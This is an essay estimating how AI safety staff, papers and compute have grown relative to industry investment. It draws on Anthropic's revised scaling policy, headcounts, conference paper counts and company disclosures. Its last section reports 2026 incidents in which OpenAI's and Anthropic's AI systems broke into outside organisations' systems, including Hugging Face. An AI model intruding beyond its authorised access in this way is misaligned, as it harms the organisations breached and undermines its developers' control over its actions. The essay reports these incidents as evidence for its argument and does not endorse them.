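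Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons for the change that bear on whether safety effort grows automatically. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it also can't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the danger grew, but it now says that government engagement is "not something that is happening organically as AI becomes more capable". This is evidence that growing danger doesn't by itself bring in government effort, although it comes from a company explaining why it has weakened a promise.

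Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had earlier helped METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, develop the idea of such policies. Karnofsky (2026) says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old rule distorted the company's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced a pause, so he felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. The next level of safeguards would probably have required protecting models from theft by state-backed attackers, and he saw no way to do that in time without a pause that might last years.

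Karnofsky also denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by racing whatever the others do, but all would prefer that everyone held back. He thinks some firms close behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. If so, the companies are unlikely to agree among themselves to hold back, and he concludes that "We can't leave this up to the companies".

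Karnofsky's account is also some of the best evidence that safety work needs a push. He believes the old policy got Anthropic to protect its models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) in chemistry and biology to a degree it would not otherwise have reached. Researchers prioritized the necessary filters largely because the policy pressured them to. If a company with many safety-minded employees needed a written rule to get this done, commercial motives alone would probably have produced less. The push also spread beyond Anthropic. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks. Still, Karnofsky is guessing about what would have happened without the policy, and he isn't sure this particular goal deserved so much effort.

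The critics mostly accept that the old pledge was unworkable, but they object that people relied on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in its discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind them even if they later wanted to abandon it. Another commenter argued that developers partly shape political will themselves, and that Anthropic should tell the public a pause is possible and desirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with announcing the change before it had to break the promise. But he expects the change to make other developers less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and doubts that Anthropic will invest enough in precautions once it no longer has to stop when they are missing.

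An earlier retreat concerned Anthropic's 2023 promise to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model under the third level without defining the fourth in the detail it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated.

Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, are less worried about the loss of the pledge, partly because they already thought a pause unlikely, and partly because the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody would keep. But they suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. If that minimum were a share of the company's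 total, $a$ would be at least 1 for as long as Anthropic kept the promise.

In November 2026, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, moving technical staff to safety and security in the meantime, according to Scripps News's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The race model doesn't allow for such a decision. The timing also supports the optimists' point about visible accidents, because the pause followed a run of incidents since July, listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, in which companies disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations. But six weeks is a short delay, and Amodei, who announced it in an essay calling for more regulation, still described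 stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz, who had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, could reasonably say that it hasn't yet.

### Effort that comes too late

Even if the industry hired safety researchers in proportion to its growth, it might hire them after the best time for some of their work had passed. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the 2014 essay discussed earlier, Ord asks when an hour of each kind of work is most valuable.

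Steering a field away from the wrong problem is worth more in its first year than in its tenth, because more of the work is still to come. Enlarging a field is also worth more early, because recruits bring in others. If one extra researcher leads to growth of 25 per cent a year, the field has about three more people after five years and nine more after ten. Ord adds that such growth levels off once a movement has reached the people most easily drawn to it. This means that if the industry's own hiring would eventually have taken the field to the same size, the extra researcher has brought the growth forward but not added to it in the long run.

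Some research also has to happen in sequence, so more money cannot speed it up much. Suppose a safety technique needs six stages of a year each, and the industry starts paying for it four years before the dangerous system arrives. The technique will be two years late whether ten people work on each stage or a thousand. Anthropic's biology trial had this problem on a small scale. Training researchers takes time too. But the business examples Ord knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

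Ord thought direct work on a particular danger is usually worth more when done late, because people see a nearby threat more clearly and have better tools to deal with it. This partly supports the optimists, because an industry that funds safety only when danger is close would fund direct research when it does the most good. Someone who trusted the industry to do so could leave most of that research to the companies and spend early effort on steering and enlarging the field. Ord thought it quite plausible that an hour spent this way early would produce ten times as much value as an hour spent late, roughly the reverse of his estimate for specific research.

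His advice assumed that most of the risk from AI was decades away. Karnofsky says Anthropic's leaders now see a reasonable chance that models within two years would have triggered the old policy's strictest safeguards. If they are right, the late period has arrived, so direct research is worth doing now and donors have little time left to benefit from slow growth in the field. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, so people should plan a portfolio of work that suits that uncertainty. A sensible portfolio would include direct research in case the danger is close and field-building in case it isn't.

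### Where the two cases part

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

- Have the numbers of safety researchers and papers grown faster or slower than investment in AI?
- Do the leading developers give safety a rising, constant or falling share of their staff and compute?
- How much do AI fortunes, foundations and governments add, and would they give it without anyone asking?
- Can the field find and train researchers as fast as it receives money?
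- How much of the new effort goes to catastrophic risk, and how much to everyday product safety?
- Can AI systems do enough of the safety research to keep up with the need for it?
- When more developers gain dangerous capabilities, do they take on safety work too?
- Do existing laws demand more safety as models and companies grow, or does each increase need a new campaign?
- Did aviation, nuclear power and medicine become safer because they grew, or because people forced them to?

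## Growth of people and papers since ChatGPT

Investment in AI has boomed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the safety field has grown as well. Two public series measure the field's growth: a headcount by Stephen McAleese and a count of safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences. On these figures, the number of safety papers has increased far faster than the number of safety staff.

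### Counting people

In 2022 McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full time on AI safety, 300 of them in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy. By September 2025 his estimate was the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them technical and 500 not. He gives both estimates in a forum thread, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*. By these estimates, technical staff doubled in three years, growing by 26 per cent a year, while the whole field grew by 40 per cent a year.

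McAleese lists the organisations that work on AI safety, estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each has, and adds up the estimates. For the 2025 count he found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. He describes each final figure as an intuitive guess.

He also fitted curves to the data for 2010 to 2025, which gave annual growth of 21 per cent for technical staff, 24 per cent for technical organisations and roughly 30 per cent for non-technical staff. The curve for technical staff probably understates growth, because he counts each organisation at its present size from the year it started. For instance, he counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, when the company was new. His 2022 model, which assumed each organisation grew steadily from its founding, gave 28 per cent a year.

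Comparing the two totals directly has a different problem, because the longer 2025 list includes organisations that existed in 2022 but were not on the earlier list, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. Using the 2025 list for both years corrects for this. The organisations on it that already existed in 2022 total about 700 FTEs at the 2025 sizes McAleese gives them. Growth from 700 to 1,100 is only 17 per cent a year, and the same method gives 15 per cent for technical staff. These rates are probably too low, since many of the older organisations have expanded. For example, McAleese's figure for technical safety researchers at Anthropic rose from 15 to 40.

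Another difference between the lists has the opposite effect and lowers the estimate of growth. The 2022 total included about 80 independent researchers, students and trainees outside the listed organisations, while the 2025 list includes hardly any. Without them, the 2022 figure for technical staff falls to about 220, and technical growth rises to about 40 per cent a year. McAleese also gave a range for each organisation in 2022. The low ends add up to 99 technical researchers and the high ends to 558. If the field had 558 technical researchers in 2022, it hardly grew by 2025.

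Readers pointed out that the 2025 count misses many academics who work on safety at universities but don't belong to a safety organisation, some Chinese institutes, and researchers who split their time between safety and other work. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley thought the center had about 18 technical FTEs, while McAleese counted 10. Other errors inflate the count, such as a research group that he listed twice.

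If McAleese missed the same share of the field in both years, even half of it, the field still doubled. His growth rate is wrong only if the part he missed grew at a different pace. He suspects that it did, because academic safety work has probably grown faster than the new organisations he counts.

No newer headcount of the whole field seems to exist, but the number of new organisations is an indirect sign of growth. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a database of events in the field's history up to June 2026, lists 24 new organisations in 2024 and 7 in 2025. Hiring through new organisations could have slowed, but the count also depends on how thoroughly the database's author searched each year, and small organisations take time to become visible.

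The new organisations account for about 440 of the 1,100 FTEs on McAleese's list. Nearly a third of those 440 work at three government bodies: the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments set up all three in 2023 or 2024, after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject. Some of that hiring was a response to the industry's growth, but people had also been campaigning for years for governments to act.

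### Counting papers

The second series comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a July 2026 forum post that covers all 55,794 papers accepted by the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 through ICML 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers as AI safety.

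| Year | Safety papers | Safety share | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

From 2022 to 2025, the last complete year, the number of safety papers grew by 149 per cent a year and the total number of papers by 35 per cent. The conferences accepted 20 to 30 per cent of submissions throughout, so easier acceptance doesn't explain the increase. Safety's share of papers nearly tripled in 2024, then rose by a factor of about 1.5 in 2025 and 1.4 in 2026.

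The boundary of the safety class is fuzzy, as the paper behind the conference count acknowledges. A paper on why a chatbot invents facts belongs under truthfulness, and one on whether it hides its aims belongs under safety, but one on detecting when it knowingly gives a false answer could fit either. The largest group of safety papers, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), borders on an older field called explainable AI, which is counted under truthfulness. Safety also overlaps with ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analysed 3,550 papers and found that research in the two fields shares core concerns. The prompts used for the conference count and the model's reasoning for every paper are public, so others can check how much the result depends on these classification choices.

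The count's definition of a safety paper is also narrow. The count includes only nine safety papers from 2019, when attacks that fool image classifiers were already a busy research topic, so it must leave out most of that work. Similar work on chatbots probably qualifies more easily, because the definition is meant for frontier systems and for models with the wrong goals. If so, part of the rise in safety papers reflects machine-learning research as a whole turning to language models.

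A broader definition gives slower growth from a much larger base. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. Because there is no authoritative definition, ETO trained a classifier on articles labelled by analysts, according to its *How we define AI safety*. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. The yearly number rose by 312 per cent, or about 33 per cent a year, but safety still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that all AI research more than doubled from 2017 to 2022. If it grew at a similar rate from 2018 to 2023, the elasticity $a$ of safety articles with respect to all AI articles was at most about 2, compared with about 3 for the conference papers. Safety's share of research rose in both cases,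 but ETO's figures stop before most of the growth at the conferences.

### Set against the industry's growth

To estimate $a$, one divides the logarithm of yearly growth in safety resources by the logarithm of yearly growth in the industry. If $g_S$ and $g_I$ are the two growth rates,

$$a = \frac{\ln(1+g_S)}{\ln(1+g_I)}$$

With technical staff growing by 26 per cent and the industry by 72 per cent, the exponent is $0.231/0.542$, or about 0.43. A tenfold rise in investment would then multiply technical staff by only 2.7.

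Capital spending is the most obvious measure of investment. The technology companies with the largest data centres spent $159 billion in 2022 and $416 billion in 2025, an average rise of 38 per cent a year, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The rate is much higher when measured from 2023, because spending dipped slightly that year. The research organisation Epoch AI fitted a curve to five companies' financial filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025 and found growth of 72 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 66 to 78.

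Developers' revenue has grown faster than that. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose about tenfold between early 2024 and August 2025, or about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). It has since grown at least as fast, from an annual rate of about $18 billion in August 2025 to more than $100 billion one year later, according to figures in Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

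The last three columns of the table give the estimate of $a$ for each pairing, with the yearly growth of each safety series in brackets.

| Measure of the industry | Growth per year | Technical staff (26%) | All safety staff (40%) | Safety papers (149%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers, 2022–25 | 35% | 0.77 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Capital spending, 2022–25 | 38% | 0.72 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Capital spending, mid-2023 to 2025 | 72% | 0.43 | 0.62 | 1.7 |
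| New AI computing capacity, since 2024 | 150% | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| Developers' revenue, 2024 to August 2025 | 300% | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Frontier training compute, since 2020 | 400% | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

These figures are rough because the periods don't match exactly, and the staff columns are less reliable than the papers column. If the field grew by only 15 to 17 per cent a year, as the 2025 list suggests when applied to both years, the figures for technical staff would fall by more than a third and those for all staff by more than half. The figure for all staff against capital spending since 2022, which is the one clear case of staff growing as fast as spending, would drop from 1.1 to about 0.5.

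Measuring AI investment by capital spending probably overstates how well safety has kept up, because the total includes data centres for ordinary cloud services and Epoch AI cannot separate the AI portion. If AI's share of the spending rose from a quarter in 2022 to three-quarters in 2025, AI spending would have grown by about 99 per cent a year, and $a$ would be about 0.34 for technical staff, 0.49 for all staff and 1.3 for papers.

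Counting the missing academics could raise the staff estimates again. If each conference paper takes one person a year of work, and people outside McAleese's organisations wrote 30 of the papers in 2022 and 550 in 2025, the technical field would have grown from about 330 to 1,150 people, or 52 per cent a year. The exponent against capital spending since mid-2023 would then be 0.77 instead of 0.43, still below 1.

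An exponent of 1 means a constant safety share only when both quantities are of the same kind. This holds when safety papers are compared with AI papers, and safety's share of papers has clearly risen. For people, the right comparison would be between safety staff and AI staff. One reader of McAleese's count noted that OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78 per cent a year, which suggests that the leading companies have expanded much faster than the safety field.

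Choosing a faster-growing measure of the industry lowers $a$, but it lowers $b$, the exponent of required effort, in the same proportion. If the safety work needed doubles every year, $b$ is about 1.3 measured against capital spending since mid-2023 and about 0.43 measured against training compute. For all safety staff, $a$ is 0.62 and 0.21 respectively, a little under half of $b$ in both cases. The lower value of $a$ therefore doesn't mean the field is further behind, since both values describe the same growth in staff.

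Spending seems to have accelerated in 2026. Vanguard puts the year's total at $777 billion, including analysts' forecasts, and Goldman (2026), in *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year*, reported that four companies alone could spend more than $700 billion. To match the increase from $416 billion to $777 billion, the safety field would have had to grow from 1,100 FTEs to more than 2,000 in one year.

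### Where the new papers come from

These estimates of $a$ cover all growth, whatever caused it. To separate the causes, the conference count included a full-text search of the safety papers for known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, with a language model checking each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a connection. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose text could be retrieved had one, or 16 per cent.

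The 2019 figure is based on only nine papers, but the decline also appears when 2026 is compared with all earlier years. About 600 papers across all years have a connection, which means that roughly a third of those before 2026 did. The count is thought to have missed about 10 per cent of the links to organisations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to 17 or 18 per cent. Papers with no known connection rose from 4 to 804, so most of the growth has come from people outside the dedicated safety field.

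Donors evidently did not pay for most of this research directly. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), long the field's largest donor, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, about 5 per cent of the safety papers. This is the best public evidence that safety research can grow automatically, but it measures automatic growth only roughly. The known organisations include Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which may do safety research for commercial reasons, so some of the connected papers could also reflect automatic growth. Some of the unconnected papers might not exist without earlier field-building.

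Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers, shows how this can happen. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces it back to safety papers from 2016 and 2017. The same database contains 25 papers on the method from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025, by which time it had become a standard way to make chatbots useful. Commercial demand can explain most of the later papers, but safety researchers started this work years before that demand existed. Counting all 1,777 as safety research would also give a far higher $a$, even though most of the papers' authors were probably just trying to build better products.

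Relabelling may also explain some of the growth, since researchers who used to call a paper "robustness" may now call it "safety", perhaps because reviewers have become interested in the subject. If safety had stayed at its 2022 share, the conferences would have accepted about 115 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999. To explain the whole trend, relabelling and misclassification would therefore have to account for nearly nine in ten of the 2026 safety papers. Even if 60 per cent of those papers were relabelled and none of the 2022 papers were, $a$ against all accepted papers would still be about 2.4.

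Studying citations, as the conference count suggests, could help to separate these explanations. If the unconnected papers mostly build on work that donors funded, earlier field-building deserves part of the credit. Researchers' careers would be useful evidence too, because someone who trained on a donor's fellowship and later joined a university may no longer show up as connected. The conference count already includes scores for how central safety is to each paper, and a falling average would suggest relabelling, where people add a safety angle to work they would have done anyway. Another test for relabelling would be to remove the sentences about motivation from each abstract and see whether the model still classifies the paper as safety.

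If safety research grows automatically, it should also grow in places that donors hardly reached. ETO's *AI safety* page shows that the number of safety articles grew by 66 per cent in the United States between 2019 and 2024, by 365 per cent in China and by 1,481 per cent in India. Safety donors have concentrated on the United States and Britain, so they are unlikely to have caused much of the rise in India. But AI research overall has also grown quickly in China and India, and without each country's total, these figures can't show whether safety's share of AI research rose there.

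University researchers also have their own reasons to take up the subject. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers that a former quantitative trader built using Anthropic's Claude models. He concluded that most were not substantive, and that academics write them mainly because language models offer an endless supply of interesting problems and publications help careers. This is one person's impression, based largely on AI-written summaries. If he is right, much of the growth in papers is automatic, since academics would have written them without any donor's help, but it has added far less relevant effort than the 149 per cent a year suggests.

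## Safety's share of staff, compute and research inside the laboratories

Academics now write many of the new safety papers, but a few companies own the most capable models and the chips needed to study them properly. If safety effort grows automatically with the industry, those companies' budgets should reflect it. Frontier developers publish very little about how much of their staff and compute goes to safety, and there seems to be no public data tracking either share over several years. Outsiders have to rely on a newspaper columnist's headcount, a disputed promise, one week of data from Anthropic and some counts of blog posts.

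### What the accounts leave out

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three AI companies: Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. As shares of operating expenses, the figures are:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | Minimax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
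| Compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30% (includes other costs) | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

The breakdown has no separate line for safety. The salary of someone who tests models for dangerous abilities falls under staff, and her experiments fall under research compute, as do those of colleagues making the models more capable. Still, the breakdown shows that if a tenth of Anthropic's research compute went to safety, that would be about 4 per cent of the company's spending. The Anthropic column is rough, because Epoch AI took it from press reports of the company's own projections. Those projections implied expenses of $9.7 billion in 2025, while Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock market listing later gave $12.65 billion.

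The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which draws on a Reuters review, reports that the draft has roughly 80 pages on risk factors but no figure for safety research. In the draft, the company tells investors that the returns on safety investment are unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. It also says that new models drive revenue, so it must keep releasing them to remain competitive. Prospectuses tend to mention every drawback that a shareholder might later sue over, so the tone shouldn't be given too much weight. Still, a company would be unlikely to describe safety research as competing for resources if growth funded it automatically.

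In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which examines the public version filed in October, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is downplaying its willingness to bear real costs for safety. The ownership structure leaves room for such costs, though. The founders will keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on key matters, and the draft states that their decisions may lower the value of the shares. Safety spending at Anthropic will therefore depend a good deal on what the seven founders want.

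### Counting safety staff

The best-known headcount comes from Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. When AI companies declined to give her figures, she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The column, as reprinted in Mint under the title *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that 373 people worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, so the safety share was at most about 3.4 per cent.

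Glass.ai used a wide definition of safety staff. It counted people who align models with human values, keep AI tools secure, or try to stop chatbots from driving users into psychosis. It also included some staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary safety fellows, and participants in bug bounties (schemes that reward people for reporting flaws). The count depends heavily on the definition. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic in early 2026, while McAleese's list from September 2025 had 40 technical safety researchers there. The difference between these counts is not evidence that Anthropic tripled its safety research in six months.

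OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is reducing risk. This objection has some merit, because an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may well work on an ordinary training team. But for the true share to be 10 per cent, Glass.ai would have had to miss about two-thirds of the safety staff, even though its definition included bug hunters.

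A low headcount doesn't prove the work is unimportant. Olson says roughly a dozen people, in a company of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning research on protein folding. She uses the example to show how much attention technology companies get for small humanitarian projects, but it also shows how much a small team can achieve when the company gives it what it needs.

Job advertisements hint at where staffing is going. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) studied them in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had grown from 17 to 31 per cent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. Research of every kind made up only 12 per cent of openings at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. The study gives no separate figure for safety roles, and a single advertisement may lead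 to ten hires or none.

Even so, hiring of this kind could lower the safety share of staff without anyone deciding to give safety less priority. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 400 are researchers, and one researcher in ten works on safety. It then hires another 1,000 people, of whom 120 are researchers, again with one in ten on safety. Safety researchers go from 40 to 52, and their share of staff falls from 4 to 2.6 per cent. The exponent $a$ for headcount is only about 0.38, although the balance between safety and capability research is unchanged. That balance may be good enough if the danger comes from what the researchers build, but safety staff ought to grow with the sales force if the danger comes from how many customers use the product and for what.

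### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

OpenAI made its 2023 pledge of compute to a new team, "Superalignment", which was to work on controlling superhuman AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike.

The pledge covered 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, though people often describe it as 20 per cent of the company's compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If compute itself had grown at that rate, and OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its 2023 chips for the full four years, the team's share would have fallen from 20 per cent to under 7 after one year and under 1 after three, without OpenAI breaking the pledge.

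OpenAI apparently never gave the team even the resources it had promised (Fortune, 2024). Leike and Sutskever resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a ‘Right To Warn’ About Looming Trouble*).

In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20 per cent of the company's computing resources for safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Taken literally, this version is stronger than the original because it rises with OpenAI's compute, so $a$ would be 1 instead of zero. But "safety measures" could cover far more than research on controlling superhuman systems. A filter that checks every ChatGPT conversation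 is a safety measure, and OpenAI would need more filtering as its users multiplied, even without the pledge.

OpenAI closed another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. Closing a team doesn't necessarily reduce the work, since its members may continue it elsewhere in the company, and OpenAI told Olson a month later that its safety teams were large and growing. Superalignment is clearer evidence of a shortfall, because both the team's leader and outside reporting say the team never received the promised compute. OpenAI had publicly committed to a specific amount and was growing very fast at the time. If product teams could still get chips ahead of safety researchers under those conditions, growth alone does little to guarantee that the researchers will get any.

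### Anthropic's 6 per cent

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that safety work had taken about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research and development in a sample week, and 12 per cent of the compute used for AI-led research. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives the dates as 13 to 20 July and lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation among the work counted as safety. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's reasons for publishing, including that compute is among the easiest inputs to verify.

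The 6 per cent excludes the compute that serves customers. If research takes about 60 per cent of Anthropic's compute, as Epoch AI's figures for 2025 suggest, safety research gets less than 4 per cent of the total. However, The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic calls the figures conservative, because it counted compute as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Safety research also tends to need less compute than large training runs, so a company could devote a much larger share of its researchers than of its chips to safety.

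Safety research can receive a lot of compute even if its share is 6 per cent. By You's estimate, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If 60 per cent of that went to research, and 6 per cent of the research compute went to safety, safety research used about $360 million worth in three months. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute for all purposes in the whole of 2023. People who expect safety resources to grow automatically can fairly point out that no donor could have bought safety researchers this much compute, and that the money came from sales of Claude.

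But nobody can calculate $a$ from one week. Anthropic's yearly rate of compute spending has risen about 92-fold since 2023. Suppose that research has kept the same share of compute throughout. The safety share of research compute in 2023, which Anthropic hasn't published, then decides the answer:

| Safety share in 2023 | Safety share in 2026 | Growth in safety compute | Exponent $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
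| 2% | 6% | 277-fold | 1.24 |
| 6% | 6% | 92-fold | 1 |
| 20% | 6% | 28-fold | 0.73 |

Anthropic's disclosures are compatible with all three histories. The company plans to publish the figures regularly, and a second and third set would be more useful than any refinement of the first. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated to slow down. It seems to regard its present allocation as partly a result of competition, much as the race models would predict.

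Comparing companies also requires a common definition of safety work. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose rules for a scheme that would limit the compute spent on capability. They want the rules to work even when companies relabel projects to get round them, so they would rather count harmless work as capability than let capability work pass as something else. This approach is sensible for limiting capability, but it will understate safety effort. A rule that rewarded companies for a high safety share would also have to guard against relabelling, because relabelling a project is much cheaper than hiring a safety team.

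Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want independent auditors to verify regular disclosures of how companies divide their compute. In their hypothetical example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capability research and 4 per cent for other research, including safety. Other research therefore gets about 6 per cent of all research compute, close to Anthropic's real figure. After the company moves compute away from capability research, that research uses 19 per cent of total compute and other research uses 11 per cent. Other research's share of research compute rises from 6 to 37 per cent because somebody has restrained capability research, without the company having to grow.

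### Counting what the companies publish

Publications go back further than any of these figures, so they can at least show a trend. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 from Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share.

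OpenAI's share was rising and DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly. Anthropic's was falling, which surprised Finke because people in AI safety generally think Anthropic does the most for safety. He suggested that someone who judged the companies only on recent output might rate them about equal.

The samples are small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so in a typical year a single post moves the safety share by about 17 percentage points. Finke's confidence intervals for the companies overlap or nearly do, even at the 90 per cent level. He also weights every post equally, so a short announcement counts as much as a post reporting a year of research by twenty people.

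One of the more serious problems readers raised with the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* is that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program didn't visit. If Anthropic has been moving safety posts there, safety's share of the posts on its main site would fall even if its research hadn't changed. Finke agreed that he needed to make a second version.

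The other objection was that the companies keep most of their capability research on language models secret, which could produce a false trend. Suppose a company completes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects every year. At first it publishes all of the safety projects and 40 of the capability projects, so safety makes up 20 per cent of its publications. When competition increases, it publishes only 10 of the capability projects, and safety's share rises to 50 per cent. OpenAI's rising share could have the same cause. Secrecy can also have the opposite effect. Finke had heard from safety researchers at DeepMind who seemed to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish.

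Finke thought it would be rational for OpenAI to do more safety research as its models became more powerful. His data are consistent with that, but about equally consistent with OpenAI becoming more secretive. The data don't establish a decline at Anthropic. Finke suggests counting preprints weighted by number of authors, which would measure effort better but would still miss research that the companies never release.

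### Whether accidents bring lasting resources

The incidents of 2026 are a more direct test of one of the optimists' claims, that visible harm makes companies spend on safety. In July, OpenAI's models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused some training after it found out, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. In September, OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations, and the company reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. In its public filing in October, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

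These are large responses. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 150 people would be nearly 3 per cent of its staff, and more than the total safety staff Glass.ai found there in March. This happened without a grant or a training programme. But the engineers' new work included keeping the service running, which customers would demand anyway, so not all of them count as additional safety staff.

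A single transfer also raises the amount of safety effort without changing how it grows. If Anthropic doubled its staff and moved nobody else to safety, the 150 would fall from 2.8 per cent of employees to 1.4. Accidents would raise $a$ only if they kept happening and each brought in more people than the last, or if one accident permanently changed how the company divides its budget.

Pauses are the least durable kind of response. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, by mid-November. He also mentions that OpenAI now has outside evaluators working partly inside the company. Such an arrangement may well outlast the alarm that led to it, because ending it would be embarrassing.

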